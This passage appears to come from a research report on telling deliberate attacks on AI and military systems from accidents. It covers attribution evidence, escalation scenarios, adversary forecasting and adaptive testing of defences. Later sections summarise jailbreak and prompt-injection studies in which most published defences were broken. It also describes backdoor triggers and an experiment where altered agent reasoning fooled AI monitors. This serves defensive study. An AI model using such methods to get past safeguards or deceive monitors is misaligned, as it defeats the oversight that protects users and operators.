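When a system gets something badly wrong, its operator has to work out whether an opponent caused it, and the output is rarely enough to tell. Richard and colleagues imagine an AI agent that reorders an army's priorities, either because new intelligence justifies the change or because the agent has misread the commander's intent. The new list would look the same in both cases, and also if the enemy had planted a sentence in a captured document. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* lists both natural distortion of a signal, including distortion from space, and deliberate distortion by a government as possible causes of a military crisis involving AI. A receiver might pick up much the same noise in both cases.

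### Four kinds of evidence

Coastal surveillance software might miss three boats in a month, and the police might later learn that all three carried smuggled goods. Investigators can check whether the failure recurs under the same conditions, whether the misses served someone's interest, what the logs and data contain, and whether the problem appears elsewhere after a repair.

If the software misses similar boats in every test on a rough sea, it has a weakness that can cause misses even when nobody is exploiting it. But smugglers may have found the same weakness and waited for rough nights. Similarly, KataGo misjudged rings of stones whether or not a player had built them on purpose. A failure that never recurs is also ambiguous, because the smugglers may have stopped using a trick, or a rare mix of weather and traffic may have caused the miss.

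Who benefited looks like stronger evidence. Bayes' rule gives its weight:

odds of an attack afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | accident)

Suppose the investigators start with odds of 1 to 20 that the misses were an attack. Smugglers who could cause misses would cause them for their own boats, so P(evidence | attack) is about 1. If a fifth of the boats at night carry smuggled goods, the probability that three accidental misses would all involve smugglers is 0.2³, or 1 in 125. Multiplying the starting odds by 125 gives 125 to 20, or about 6 to 1 in favour of an attack.

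This calculation assumes that the police hear about every miss. If they find out only when smuggled goods turn up on shore, every miss they hear about will involve a smuggler, whatever caused the miss. The software may have missed a dozen fishing boats that month without anyone noticing. In that case, P(evidence | accident) is also about 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 20.

Logs can provide more specific evidence. Richard and colleagues review three ways to find out why an agent's behaviour changed. Investigators can trace which memories, tools and messages the agent used, but the trace does not show which of them caused the change. They can replay a run from recorded inputs, changing one at a time, but this reproduces only what the recording captured. They can also change the agent's memory while holding everything else constant, which can show that a memory caused the behaviour. To learn where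 that memory came from, they also need a source label that the system wrote when it stored the memory, and operators rarely keep such labels.

At the port, investigators could replay the morning's briefing without the thieves' sentence. If Pier 4 reappeared in the count, the sentence had caused the omission. They would still have to find out who wrote it and why, since an honest dock worker might also ask the office to ignore duplicates.

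An opponent may also erase traces or plant false ones. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment on language models that judge records of what an agent did. Changing the agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

What happens after a repair can also help distinguish an attack from an accident. If engineers fix the software's trouble with rough seas and it then starts missing boats close to the harbour wall, someone may be looking for new gaps. But the repair may have created the new fault, or the engineers may have found an old one because they were watching more closely. A month without new failures is only weak evidence that the original failure was an accident, since the smugglers may have moved to another coast.

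### A drone across the border

UNIDIR describes a surveillance drone that tracks movement along a contested border. Its developers trained a visual navigation system on real and simulated flights and added it to satellite navigation, partly to protect against jamming and spoofing. The visual system fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone flies into the neighbouring country's airspace at a time of high tension. UNIDIR warns that the neighbour could immediately take this for a provocation or an attack and respond with force.

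The government operating the drone knows it didn't order the crossing and wants to know whether a fault or interference caused it. The neighbour wants to know whether the crossing was deliberate. An explanation that the drone malfunctioned doesn't help the neighbour much, because a government that had sent it on purpose would say the same.

Suppose instead that an opponent caused the crossing by falsifying the satellite signal or by corrupting the footage used to train the vision system. In the table, the false signal is strong enough to override the visual navigation.

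| Cause of the crossing | Satellite position in the drone's log | What the operating government may infer | What the neighbour may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation error with no opponent | Over the border | A fault, or interference by the neighbour | A deliberate probe |
| Neighbour falsified the signal | Still on its own side | Interference, once it learns the true route | Knows the cause but can still protest at an incursion |
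| Third state falsified the signal | Still on its own side | Interference by the neighbour | A deliberate probe |
| Third state corrupted the training footage | Over the border | A fault | A deliberate probe |

The neighbour's radar shows the same track in all four cases. Comparing the drone's log with that track can reveal a false satellite signal, but the log can't distinguish corrupted footage from an ordinary error. If the neighbour shoots the drone down, the neighbour may hold the only complete copy of the log.

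A third state that wants the other two to go to war has the easiest task, because each already suspects the other. In both of those cases the neighbour is wrong about the crossing, and its radar would not show the mistake.

### How uncertainty about the cause can feed a crisis

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (Hoffman and Kim, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes three ways AI failures can lead to escalation.

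- In accidental escalation, an offensive operation that uses AI, or interferes with an opponent's, sets off failures that nobody foresaw. A state might falsify a signal to make a drone turn back and send it across a border instead.
- In inadvertent escalation, a system that is insecure, badly trained or unsuited to the problem gives leaders bad information, and they act on it. The neighbour's own software might classify the surveillance drone as an armed one.
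- In deliberate escalation, leaders discover that someone has compromised an AI system and begin to doubt capabilities they depend on. If war already seems imminent, they may choose to strike while they still trust some of their systems.

The last route is possible even when leaders diagnose an attack correctly. It's also possible without an attack, because an ordinary bug that engineers mistake for tampering would create the same doubt. This complicates Hoffman and Kim's recommendation that militaries build in safeguards to detect a compromise. Any such detector will sometimes raise a false alarm, which during a crisis could do more harm than the intrusion the detector was meant to catch.

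Hoffman and Kim see a dilemma for leaders, who adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy but then face new uncertainty about whether the AI will fail. Because they argue from scenarios, Hoffman and Kim explain how a crisis could happen but not how likely one is.

### Two failures without a known adversary

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how an accident can resemble an attack. Patriot systems shot down two allied aircraft in the same war, and each loss helped Iraq, so an investigator who knew nothing else could have suspected an attack. The design and training problems that UNIDIR describes explain both losses without Iraqi interference. Citing John Hawley's study of Patriot among other work, UNIDIR adds that operators are especially likely to react wrongly or late to a failure when the system has long worked well.

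On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation. A person familiar with the preliminary finding told reporters that US Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

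The main official finding in public comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which said in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission also rejected the explanation that a missile aimed at the neighbouring military site had hit the school by mistake, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). That conclusion is compatible with the preliminary American account, since a crew can aim at a building without knowing that it is now a school. The Pentagon had still not released its own findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

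AI's part in the strike remains disputed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the human analysts who compile target lists over many years. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, although it is unclear whether anyone asked a computer to compare old and new pictures.

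Later reports describe failures around the software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform itself contained alerts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found that a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier had been missed, and that systems did not exchange information.

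O'Connor also mentions press reports of over-reliance on AI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, used inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. People reviewing that many targets in a day have little time to question an old record, so there could have been over-reliance even if no model misidentified the building. Knowing whether the school was among the suggested targets would help considerably in settling the dispute.

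None of these accounts suggests that anyone tampered with the target record. If an opponent had altered it, the coordinates might have been the same, but an edit history could have revealed the change. An analyst's old note and a record that nobody updated point to neglect. The failure was therefore accidental, but that doesn't excuse it. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

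### What each mistake costs

An operator who mistakes an attack for an accident leaves the vulnerability in place. For example, the port might delete the false note from its agent's memory but keep giving the agent reports from the public website. An operator who makes the opposite mistake may search for an intruder while the real fault keeps causing errors, and a government that makes it may retaliate against a state that did nothing.

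Let p be the probability that the failure was an attack, L the loss if the opening stays open, and R the loss from retaliating wrongly. Even if retaliation were certain to prevent the loss, it would be worthwhile only if

p · L > (1 − p) · R, or p > R / (R + L)

If wrongful retaliation would do nine times as much damage as leaving the opening, the government needs to be more than 90% sure that the event was an attack before it retaliates. If a repair would close the opening at a cost of one-twentieth of the damage from leaving it, the repair is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds 5%. At 30%, the government should therefore not retaliate, but it should make the repair, which doesn't require knowing who, if anyone, used the opening.

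This is harder when a government thinks it has no time. The neighbour in UNIDIR's scenario might believe the drone is guiding an attack already on its way, and so expect waiting to do harm too.

### Logs, reports and hotlines

Richard and colleagues recommend recording the source, time and route of every input an agent receives, so that investigators can later connect an output to the evidence behind it. A copy stored out of an intruder's reach would also show whether anyone had altered the log, but not whether the original input was true. In war, a detailed log of how a drone navigates is also useful to an enemy who recovers the wreck.

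Reporting incidents would help operators see patterns that a single unit can't. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The Minab inquiry shows how slowly an answer can reach the public. An investigation began in March, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and lawmakers were calling for its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Governments may withhold such findings to avoid embarrassment or to avoid revealing a weakness to an opponent, so the incidents they publish are unlikely to be representative of all incidents.

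The usual proposal for states is confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce the risk of misunderstanding and war. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, says the term entered diplomacy at the 1975 Helsinki conference, after which 35 states exchanged information about military activities, announced some in advance and let other states observe them. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, suggest that similar measures could set standards for sharing information and giving notice about military AI, but caution that such measures are not a panacea. Hoffman and Kim want states to refrain from operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is high.

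Puscas acknowledges that voluntary measures are hard to verify, that states may carry them out selectively or use them to deceive, and that a change in domestic politics can end them. But states have sometimes been more willing to join because the measures are voluntary. In the drone case, advance notice of surveillance flights would be more credible than an explanation afterwards, because the government would have given it before it needed an excuse. A dishonest government could still announce a routine flight as cover for a probe.

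A hotline would let the two governments compare the drone's log with the neighbour's radar track. If the log showed the drone on its own side of the border and the radar showed it on the other, both governments would have reason to suspect a false signal. But to make the comparison, one government would have to reveal how its drone navigates and the other how well its radar works, and each would have to believe that the other's record was genuine.

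## Whether an adversary's choices can be forecast

Operators can't learn from an ordinary test how often opponents will attack or succeed, but they might be able to forecast it. Insurers set premiums for burglary without knowing any burglar's plans. If analysts can work out which attacks are likely and how often they will come, testers can try those attacks on the system and forecast its failures much as they forecast accidents. The main argument would still be true of test error, but it would matter much less.

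### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts had this argument about terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. It multiplies three estimates for each possible attack:

risk = P(attack) × P(success if attempted) × loss from a successful attack

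Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the method in a 2010 article, and Brown and Cox criticised it in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Brown and Cox present the defence as two premises and a conclusion.

1. Every probability depends on what the person assigning it knows. This is as true of a pump failure as of a bombing.
2. Experts know something about attackers, such as how technically difficult each kind of attack is.
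3. Experts can therefore assign probabilities to attacks in the same way as to pump failures, and the expected loss is a useful first indicator of risk.

Brown and Cox accept that experts can produce such numbers, but argue that the numbers can mislead.

1. An attacker chooses according to what the attacker knows, not what the defender knows.
2. Before choosing, an attacker can do research, which may include reading the defender's own risk assessment.
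3. A probability based on the defender's knowledge may therefore be a poor forecast, and a defence based on it may be in the wrong place.

Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker picks the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. A less confident attacker might choose the attack the experts ranked first. The experts' forecast would then come true, but only because the attacker followed it, so a random ranking would have come true as well.

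Their main example works even if the defender's assessment stays secret. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender has enough resources to cut the deaths to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at each. Both sides know all this, and the attacker cares only about succeeding. The defender therefore expects plan B, uses all its resources to defend that plan's target, and forecasts 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 deaths on average.

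Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, where there is no defence. The expected number of deaths is

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

or three times the forecast. If the defender had protected both targets, it would have been 144,000. The table adds a case in which the attacker can investigate both plans, attacks only if at least one would work, and prefers A if both would.

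| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths, everything at B | Expected deaths, both targets protected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here means protecting both targets. But if the attacker can't find out anything useful, this defence leads to 60,000 more deaths on average.

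The example doesn't quite refute Ezell and colleagues. A defender who knew that the attacker could investigate B would have correctly forecast the choice as 60% B and 40% A, and Brown and Cox accept that defenders can model what attackers may learn. A defender who didn't know could still assign probabilities to the three rows. If these were 80%, 10% and 10%, putting all the defences at B would lead to about 100,000 expected deaths and protecting both targets to about 125,000, so concentrating the defence would be better. The disagreement is therefore about whether the defender has any good basis for the 80%. Brown and Cox doubt it, citing Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political judgement as evidence that experts' probabilities for the actions of foreign states and leaders were slightly less useful than random guesses. That evidence concerns human experts and politics, while attacks on software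 are far more numerous and leave better records.

But a long record can mislead too, as another of their invented examples shows.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with B, but a defender who has only the totals will strengthen the defences against A. If all the attackers switched to B and each group kept its current success rate with B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to about 49%. Attack A looked more dangerous only because the elite attackers mostly used it, and they could choose to stop using it. An operator's log of attempts to fool an AI system could be misleading in the same way.

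### Guarantees instead of forecasts

Game theory lets a defender plan without predicting the opponent's move. The defender works out the worst result of each possible defence and chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. The defender who divided ten units between two sites did this with a fixed defence. A single guard, who can't be in two places at once, can do it by choosing at random which site to guard.

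Suppose a base has two gates and one guard. An intruder will try one gate, and the guard will stop the intruder if they meet. The table gives the loss to the base.

| | Intruder at gate A | Intruder at gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at gate A | 0 | 30 |
| Guard at gate B | 90 | 0 |

If the guard always stands at A, the intruder goes to B and the base loses 30. If the guard tosses a coin each morning, the intruder goes to A and the base loses 45 on average. If the guard stands at A with probability p, the average loss is 90(1 − p) when the intruder tries A and 30p when the intruder tries B. Both equal 22.5 when p is 3/4. With any other p, the intruder could cause a larger average loss by choosing the better target.

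The base will therefore lose at most 22.5 per attack on average, even if the intruder knows that the guard is at A three days in four. This forecast is useful, although it doesn't show which gate the intruder will try. The limit holds only if the intruder doesn't know where the guard is on the day of the attack. An intruder who can look first will always choose the empty gate, which raises the average loss to 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90 = 45, more than the base would lose if the guard always stayed at A.

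A guard who correctly predicts the intruder's choice can do better than the guarantee. If the intruder wants gate A for symbolic reasons and won't settle for B, a guard who always stands at A loses nothing. The guarantee covers only the moves in the table, so it does not apply to an intruder who climbs the fence. This is the main difficulty in applying it to AI, because a trained model accepts far too many different inputs for anyone to list the loss from each. The players who beat KataGo used a kind of move that nobody had thought to include.

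Defenders can also forecast what an attacker wants and work out the attacker's choice from that. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who is uncertain how much the attacker values each target, and an attacker who can see the defences. Protecting one target makes an attack on another more likely, so a minor target can be "too secure" if its defences push attackers towards a major one. The defender in this model prefers to make the defences public because they then steer the attacker. Bier adds that occasional small attacks may be a sign of a good defence, so a count of attacks is a poor measure of how well a defence is working.

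Even the direction of an attacker's response can be hard to predict. Zhuang and Bier show that a stronger defence may lead an attacker to put in less effort, because attacking has become less worthwhile, or more effort, to make up for the lower chance of success.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used randomised schedules since August 2007. Before that, they ran one checkpoint a day and moved it between the roads into the airport in a repeating sequence, so anyone who watched long enough could tell which road it would be on. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes ARMOR, the program that replaced this routine. ARMOR also schedules police dogs in the terminals.

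For each road, the program needs an estimate of how much an attack would harm the police and benefit the attacker. It also needs probabilities for different types of attacker, such as a well-financed group or an amateur. It assumes that attackers will watch the patrols and then choose their best option, and it computes how often the police should use each combination of checkpoints. With two checkpoints and three roads, one of them unimportant, it might put both checkpoints on the important roads 70% of the time and use each of the other two combinations 15% of the time. It then draws each schedule at random with those probabilities.

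ARMOR therefore still relies on forecasts of attackers' aims and abilities, though not of their next move. In one test with two types of attacker, the best weights hardly changed as the share of one type went from 10% to 90%, which suggests that errors in estimating that share matter little.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collected the evidence on how well ARMOR works. In the mathematical model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams that picked terminals at random with equal chances. That result assumes that attackers behave as the model predicts. To test this assumption, the researchers paid volunteers to play a game in which they tried to steal treasure guarded by pirates. ARMOR's schedules did better than equal-chance schedules in every version of the game, whether or not the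 volunteers could observe the guards' habits. Volunteers playing for small payments may behave differently from terrorists.

The field evidence is much thinner. Seven stops in January 2009 turned up firearms, but nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, or whether the old schedule would have caught the same cars. Pita and colleagues concede that the deployment was not a controlled experiment. Taylor and colleagues write that switching the program off on some days to compare results would be "at best impractical and at worst unethical", and that nobody can count the attacks a patrol deterred. Tambe (2012), who helped develop ARMOR, adds that adversaries don't cooperate with evaluations and that there are few real attacks to learn from.

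Taylor and colleagues, who also include members of the development team, see strong evidence that ARMOR is better than the earlier methods. That seems right, since almost any random schedule is harder to exploit than a repeating one. But the evidence doesn't show how likely an attack on the airport is, or how likely one is to succeed.

The police deliberately made themselves less predictable. In the trade article *Police behaving predictably*, Tambe says that even someone with a copy of the software and all its inputs would have to guess the result of rolling 50 dice. That person could still work out the weights and learn which roads the police favour. ARMOR's design allows for this, because only the result of the random draw has to stay secret. A commander who has read the day's schedule knows where the checkpoints will be.

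### Creatures of habit

Most attackers are not as clever as the ones in these models. They have limited time and money, and they tend to reuse what has worked. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, built a theory on this. An exploit is a piece of code that takes advantage of a particular flaw in software. Writing one is expensive, while using it again costs little. As owners install repairs, the number of machines that an old exploit can still break into falls:

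machines still open = N · θ · e^(−λt)

N is the number of machines, θ is the share that had the flaw at the start, λ is the rate at which owners repair it and t is the time since the start. The attacker pays for a new exploit only when it would give access to enough extra machines to cover its cost. The theory predicts that attackers will be slow to start using new flaws, will prefer those that are easy to exploit and will seldom use two flaws in the same version of a program.

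Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on about two million records of attacks that the security company Symantec had detected on its customers' computers. The predictions largely held. Around 800 days passed before half of the machines that had faced one attack faced another aimed at a different flaw. Earlier research they cite found that web attacks used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws listed in public databases. A defender who expected next month's mass attacks to resemble last month's would usually have been right.

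This is good evidence that defenders can forecast how a crowd of attackers will behave, but it applies less well to a single determined attacker. Allodi and colleagues exclude specialist groups that pick a valuable target, study it and tailor the attack to it. Armies and intelligence agencies worry most about these groups. The paper's statistical model also explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines an attack reaches.

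The forecast may become less accurate if defenders act on it. Allodi and colleagues suggest that once attackers are exploiting one flaw in a program on a large scale, defenders can concentrate on other software, because mass attackers will mostly leave that program's remaining flaws alone. But if everyone repaired the first flaw and ignored the rest, the old exploit would stop working and attackers would have a reason to target the unrepaired ones.

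Many laboratory attacks on AI systems use gradients, which are calculated from the numbers inside a model and show how to change an input to move the output most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed recent research and three industry case studies. They could not identify a real attacker who used gradients, according to a summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

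In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the claim for intrusion detectors. It cites the earlier work and adds no new survey, but it gives sensible reasons. An intruder normally can't see inside a company's detector or send it test inputs, and can't change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. The paper argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made with no knowledge of the model.

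The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker would compute gradients on their own machine and the victim's records would show only the altered file or message. Attackers who avoid gradients may also be attacking in other ways. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites research that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. It also reports that most research concerns inputs altered to evade a model, while practitioners worry more about poisoned data and stolen models. An operator who forecasts attacks from the research literature might therefore prepare for the wrong kind.

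Knowing that an attack will be simple doesn't make it easy to anticipate either, because the thieves at the port could have worded their one sentence in countless ways.

### When attacks become cheaper

The Symantec records were collected by 2013, and attackers' habits depend on costs that may have changed since. In the model of Allodi and colleagues, attackers adopt a new flaw sooner when an exploit for it costs less to write. An apparent exception in their data illustrates the effect of cost. Attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which the theory predicted they would rarely do. The published code for one exploit was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second had cost almost nothing to write.

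AI tools could make many exploits easier to develop. The systems in DARPA's 2025 contest could already find software flaws without human help. They were built for defence, and finding a flaw is only part of writing an exploit, but the same ability would save an attacker work. Trial and error has also become easier to automate, as the success of Gray Swan's program for attacking AI agents shows. An attacker with such a program wouldn't need to understand gradients or know much about the target.

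Both examples come from tests and don't measure what ordinary criminals do, but they give a reason to doubt that an attacker's lack of skill will remain a dependable limit. The figure of 800 days is probably too long for today's attackers, though the model can't produce a new one without current costs. If defenders use AI to fix flaws faster and at lower cost, old exploits lose their value sooner, and attackers have to look for new ones more often. A defender could then suffer fewer successful attacks but find the next one harder to predict.

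### Predictable to one side only

Predictability depends on who is forecasting, and manipulation often makes a system easier for the attacker to predict but harder for its operator.

Suppose a recognition model misses one missile launcher in 100, and neither side can tell which ones it will miss. Both sides' best forecast for each launcher is then a 1% chance of a miss. Now suppose the enemy plants a backdoor in the model and paints the trigger on 20 of the enemy's 100 launchers. The model misses all 20 and still misses 1% of the others. The table gives the average squared difference between forecast and result, where 0 is perfect.

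| Forecaster | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who still expects 1% | 0.010 | 0.204 |
| Operator who knows that 20 have the trigger, but not which | 0.010 | 0.165 |
| Enemy who painted the triggers | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The operator's forecasts become about 20 times worse, while the enemy's become slightly better. The middle row is the most relevant to the objection that operators can forecast their opponents. This operator has an excellent forecast of the attack, including the exact number of launchers affected, and can correctly expect about 21 misses in 100. That is enough to decide whether to keep using the model, but the operator would need to know where the enemy put the triggers to decide whether to trust the model's output for the vehicle now on the screen.

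The airport police gained the same kind of advantage by placing checkpoints at random, since they know where the checkpoints are and an attacker doesn't. In both cases the advantage ends when the other side learns the secret. If the operator captures a launcher and works out what the pattern does, the operator can predict the misses as well as the enemy can, at least until the enemy paints over the pattern.

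Some attacks make a system less predictable to the attacker as well as the defender. An attacker who jams a drone's navigation, for example, may not know where it will come down. That may still suit an attacker who only wants the drone to miss its target.

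## What testing can establish when someone wants the system to fail

An operator who can't predict what an opponent will try can ask someone to play the opponent first. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. A score on a fixed test set gives different evidence because the testers choose the cases beforehand. A mathematical guarantee covers every input in a stated set without testing each one.

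### Three kinds of evidence

Take the hypothetical checkpoint camera again, with its 1,000 vehicles. Its worst-case error is 41%, but the testers don't know that.

In a fixed test on unaltered vehicles, the camera has an error rate of 1%, with a confidence interval to account for chance. Testers can use this result to forecast how the camera will do on similar vehicles whose drivers don't try to fool it. If they add known tricks to the test, they can also forecast how it will do against drivers who copy those tricks, but not against drivers who look for new ones.

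Suppose the testers then hire an attacker, who finds working changes for 250 vehicles. They now know that the worst-case error is at least 26%. It could be much higher, because a better attacker might have found more. If the attacker had found nothing, the testers would have learned only that this attacker failed with this knowledge and this much time.

A guarantee limits the figure from the other side. Suppose a proof shows that, for 520 of the vehicles the camera judges correctly, no small change can alter the answer. Then, however clever the opponent,

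26% ≤ worst-case error ≤ 48%

A robustness certificate, as defined in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), is a proof that a model's prediction stays the same for every input within a set distance of the original. If the prediction could change, the method must decline to certify it. Some methods need access to the model's internals, which usually limits them to smaller models. Others work on any model but have to run it many times.

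Randomised smoothing is a common method that works on any model. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each copy and gives the most common answer. If that answer would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no alteration shorter than

s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. With s = 0.25, this certifies a distance of about 0.62. Running 100,000 copies instead would raise it to 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing adds only about half as much distance again.

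A certificate shows that an answer stays the same under a stated set of changes to the input, but the answer can still be wrong. *Position* (2025), a machine learning conference paper, adds that an attacker may already have altered the input. If a driver has disguised a missile launcher as a lorry, the camera system may certify the answer "lorry". The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside the stated set, such as throwing a tarpaulin over the whole vehicle. For emails and reports, even defining a useful set is hard, because adding one word can reverse the meaning while a complete rewrite can leave it unchanged.

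### Twelve defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known adaptive evaluation of defences for language models. It reports attacks on 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get around the developer's rules. Some defences added wording to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, and others used a separate detector or a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about.

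Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. Each was then tested with the method judged most likely to defeat it: gradient-based attacks, trial-and-error training, automated search or human attackers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that relied on extra wording in the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but let through over 95% of the new ones. Against a model trained to resist injection, attack success rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant detector still let through 71%.

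Against one defence, automated search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the design and 76% of the time with no information about it. Keeping the design secret would have helped, but most attempts would still have succeeded.

More than 500 people also competed online to break the defences. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers collectively succeeded in 100%. This comparison favours the humans, because only one of them had to succeed in each case.

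Automated attackers have since improved. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its attack program substantially outperformed human attackers on scenarios from a later public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). OpenAI cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that the program would miss.

The 12 results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks was poor evidence that a defence would resist an attacker who adapts. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different tests for different defences, and they don't show how often criminals would succeed.

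An operator can't correct for this by adding a standard margin to the fixed-attack score, because the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each of several defences with the strongest adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On another, the gap was 11.5 points. Some of the defences that had done best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

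A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an attack program that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count these runs as evidence that its defence resists adaptive attacks.

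### Defences that held

Some defences have done fairly well in adaptive tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to block dangerous questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one serious flaw, after 30 hours, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions (a universal jailbreak). In a month-long trial on real traffic, the filter flagged only about one request in 2,000.

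Such a result can be a poor forecast of what other people could do. Paid testers made 569,000 attempts on an earlier version of the filter without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside that programme then found some, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues set an attack program against a chatbot that held three secrets. They tested nine set-ups, each for up to 500 rounds of ten attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself broke within 300 rounds. The attacks usually achieved almost nothing for many rounds and then succeeded in a single round. The earliest success came at round 39 and the latest at round 277. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have approved two defences that broke within the next 80.

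The defence that held was a few lines of ordinary software that blocked any reply containing text from the confidential instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 it describes would make 30,000. But the filter and the scoring both looked for exact text, so if a secret had come out in altered form, the filter might have missed it and the researchers would have recorded no leak. The company behind the study also promotes its own testing product in the paper.

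Progent, a set of rules outside the model that decides which tools an agent may use, has also held up in a small test. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. A fully adaptive attacker should do at least as well as a fixed one, because they can still use the old attacks. The lower figure therefore suggests that the new attack was weak or that the difference was due to chance. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point, from a weak model and a single attack template.

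Google DeepMind's latest test shows how strongly the outcome depends on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker made up of 16 AI agents that shared notes. The attacker could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and it succeeded if the target used a tool unrelated to the user's request. The Gemini targets ran without their usual outside protections. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt, first against agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and then against agents on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

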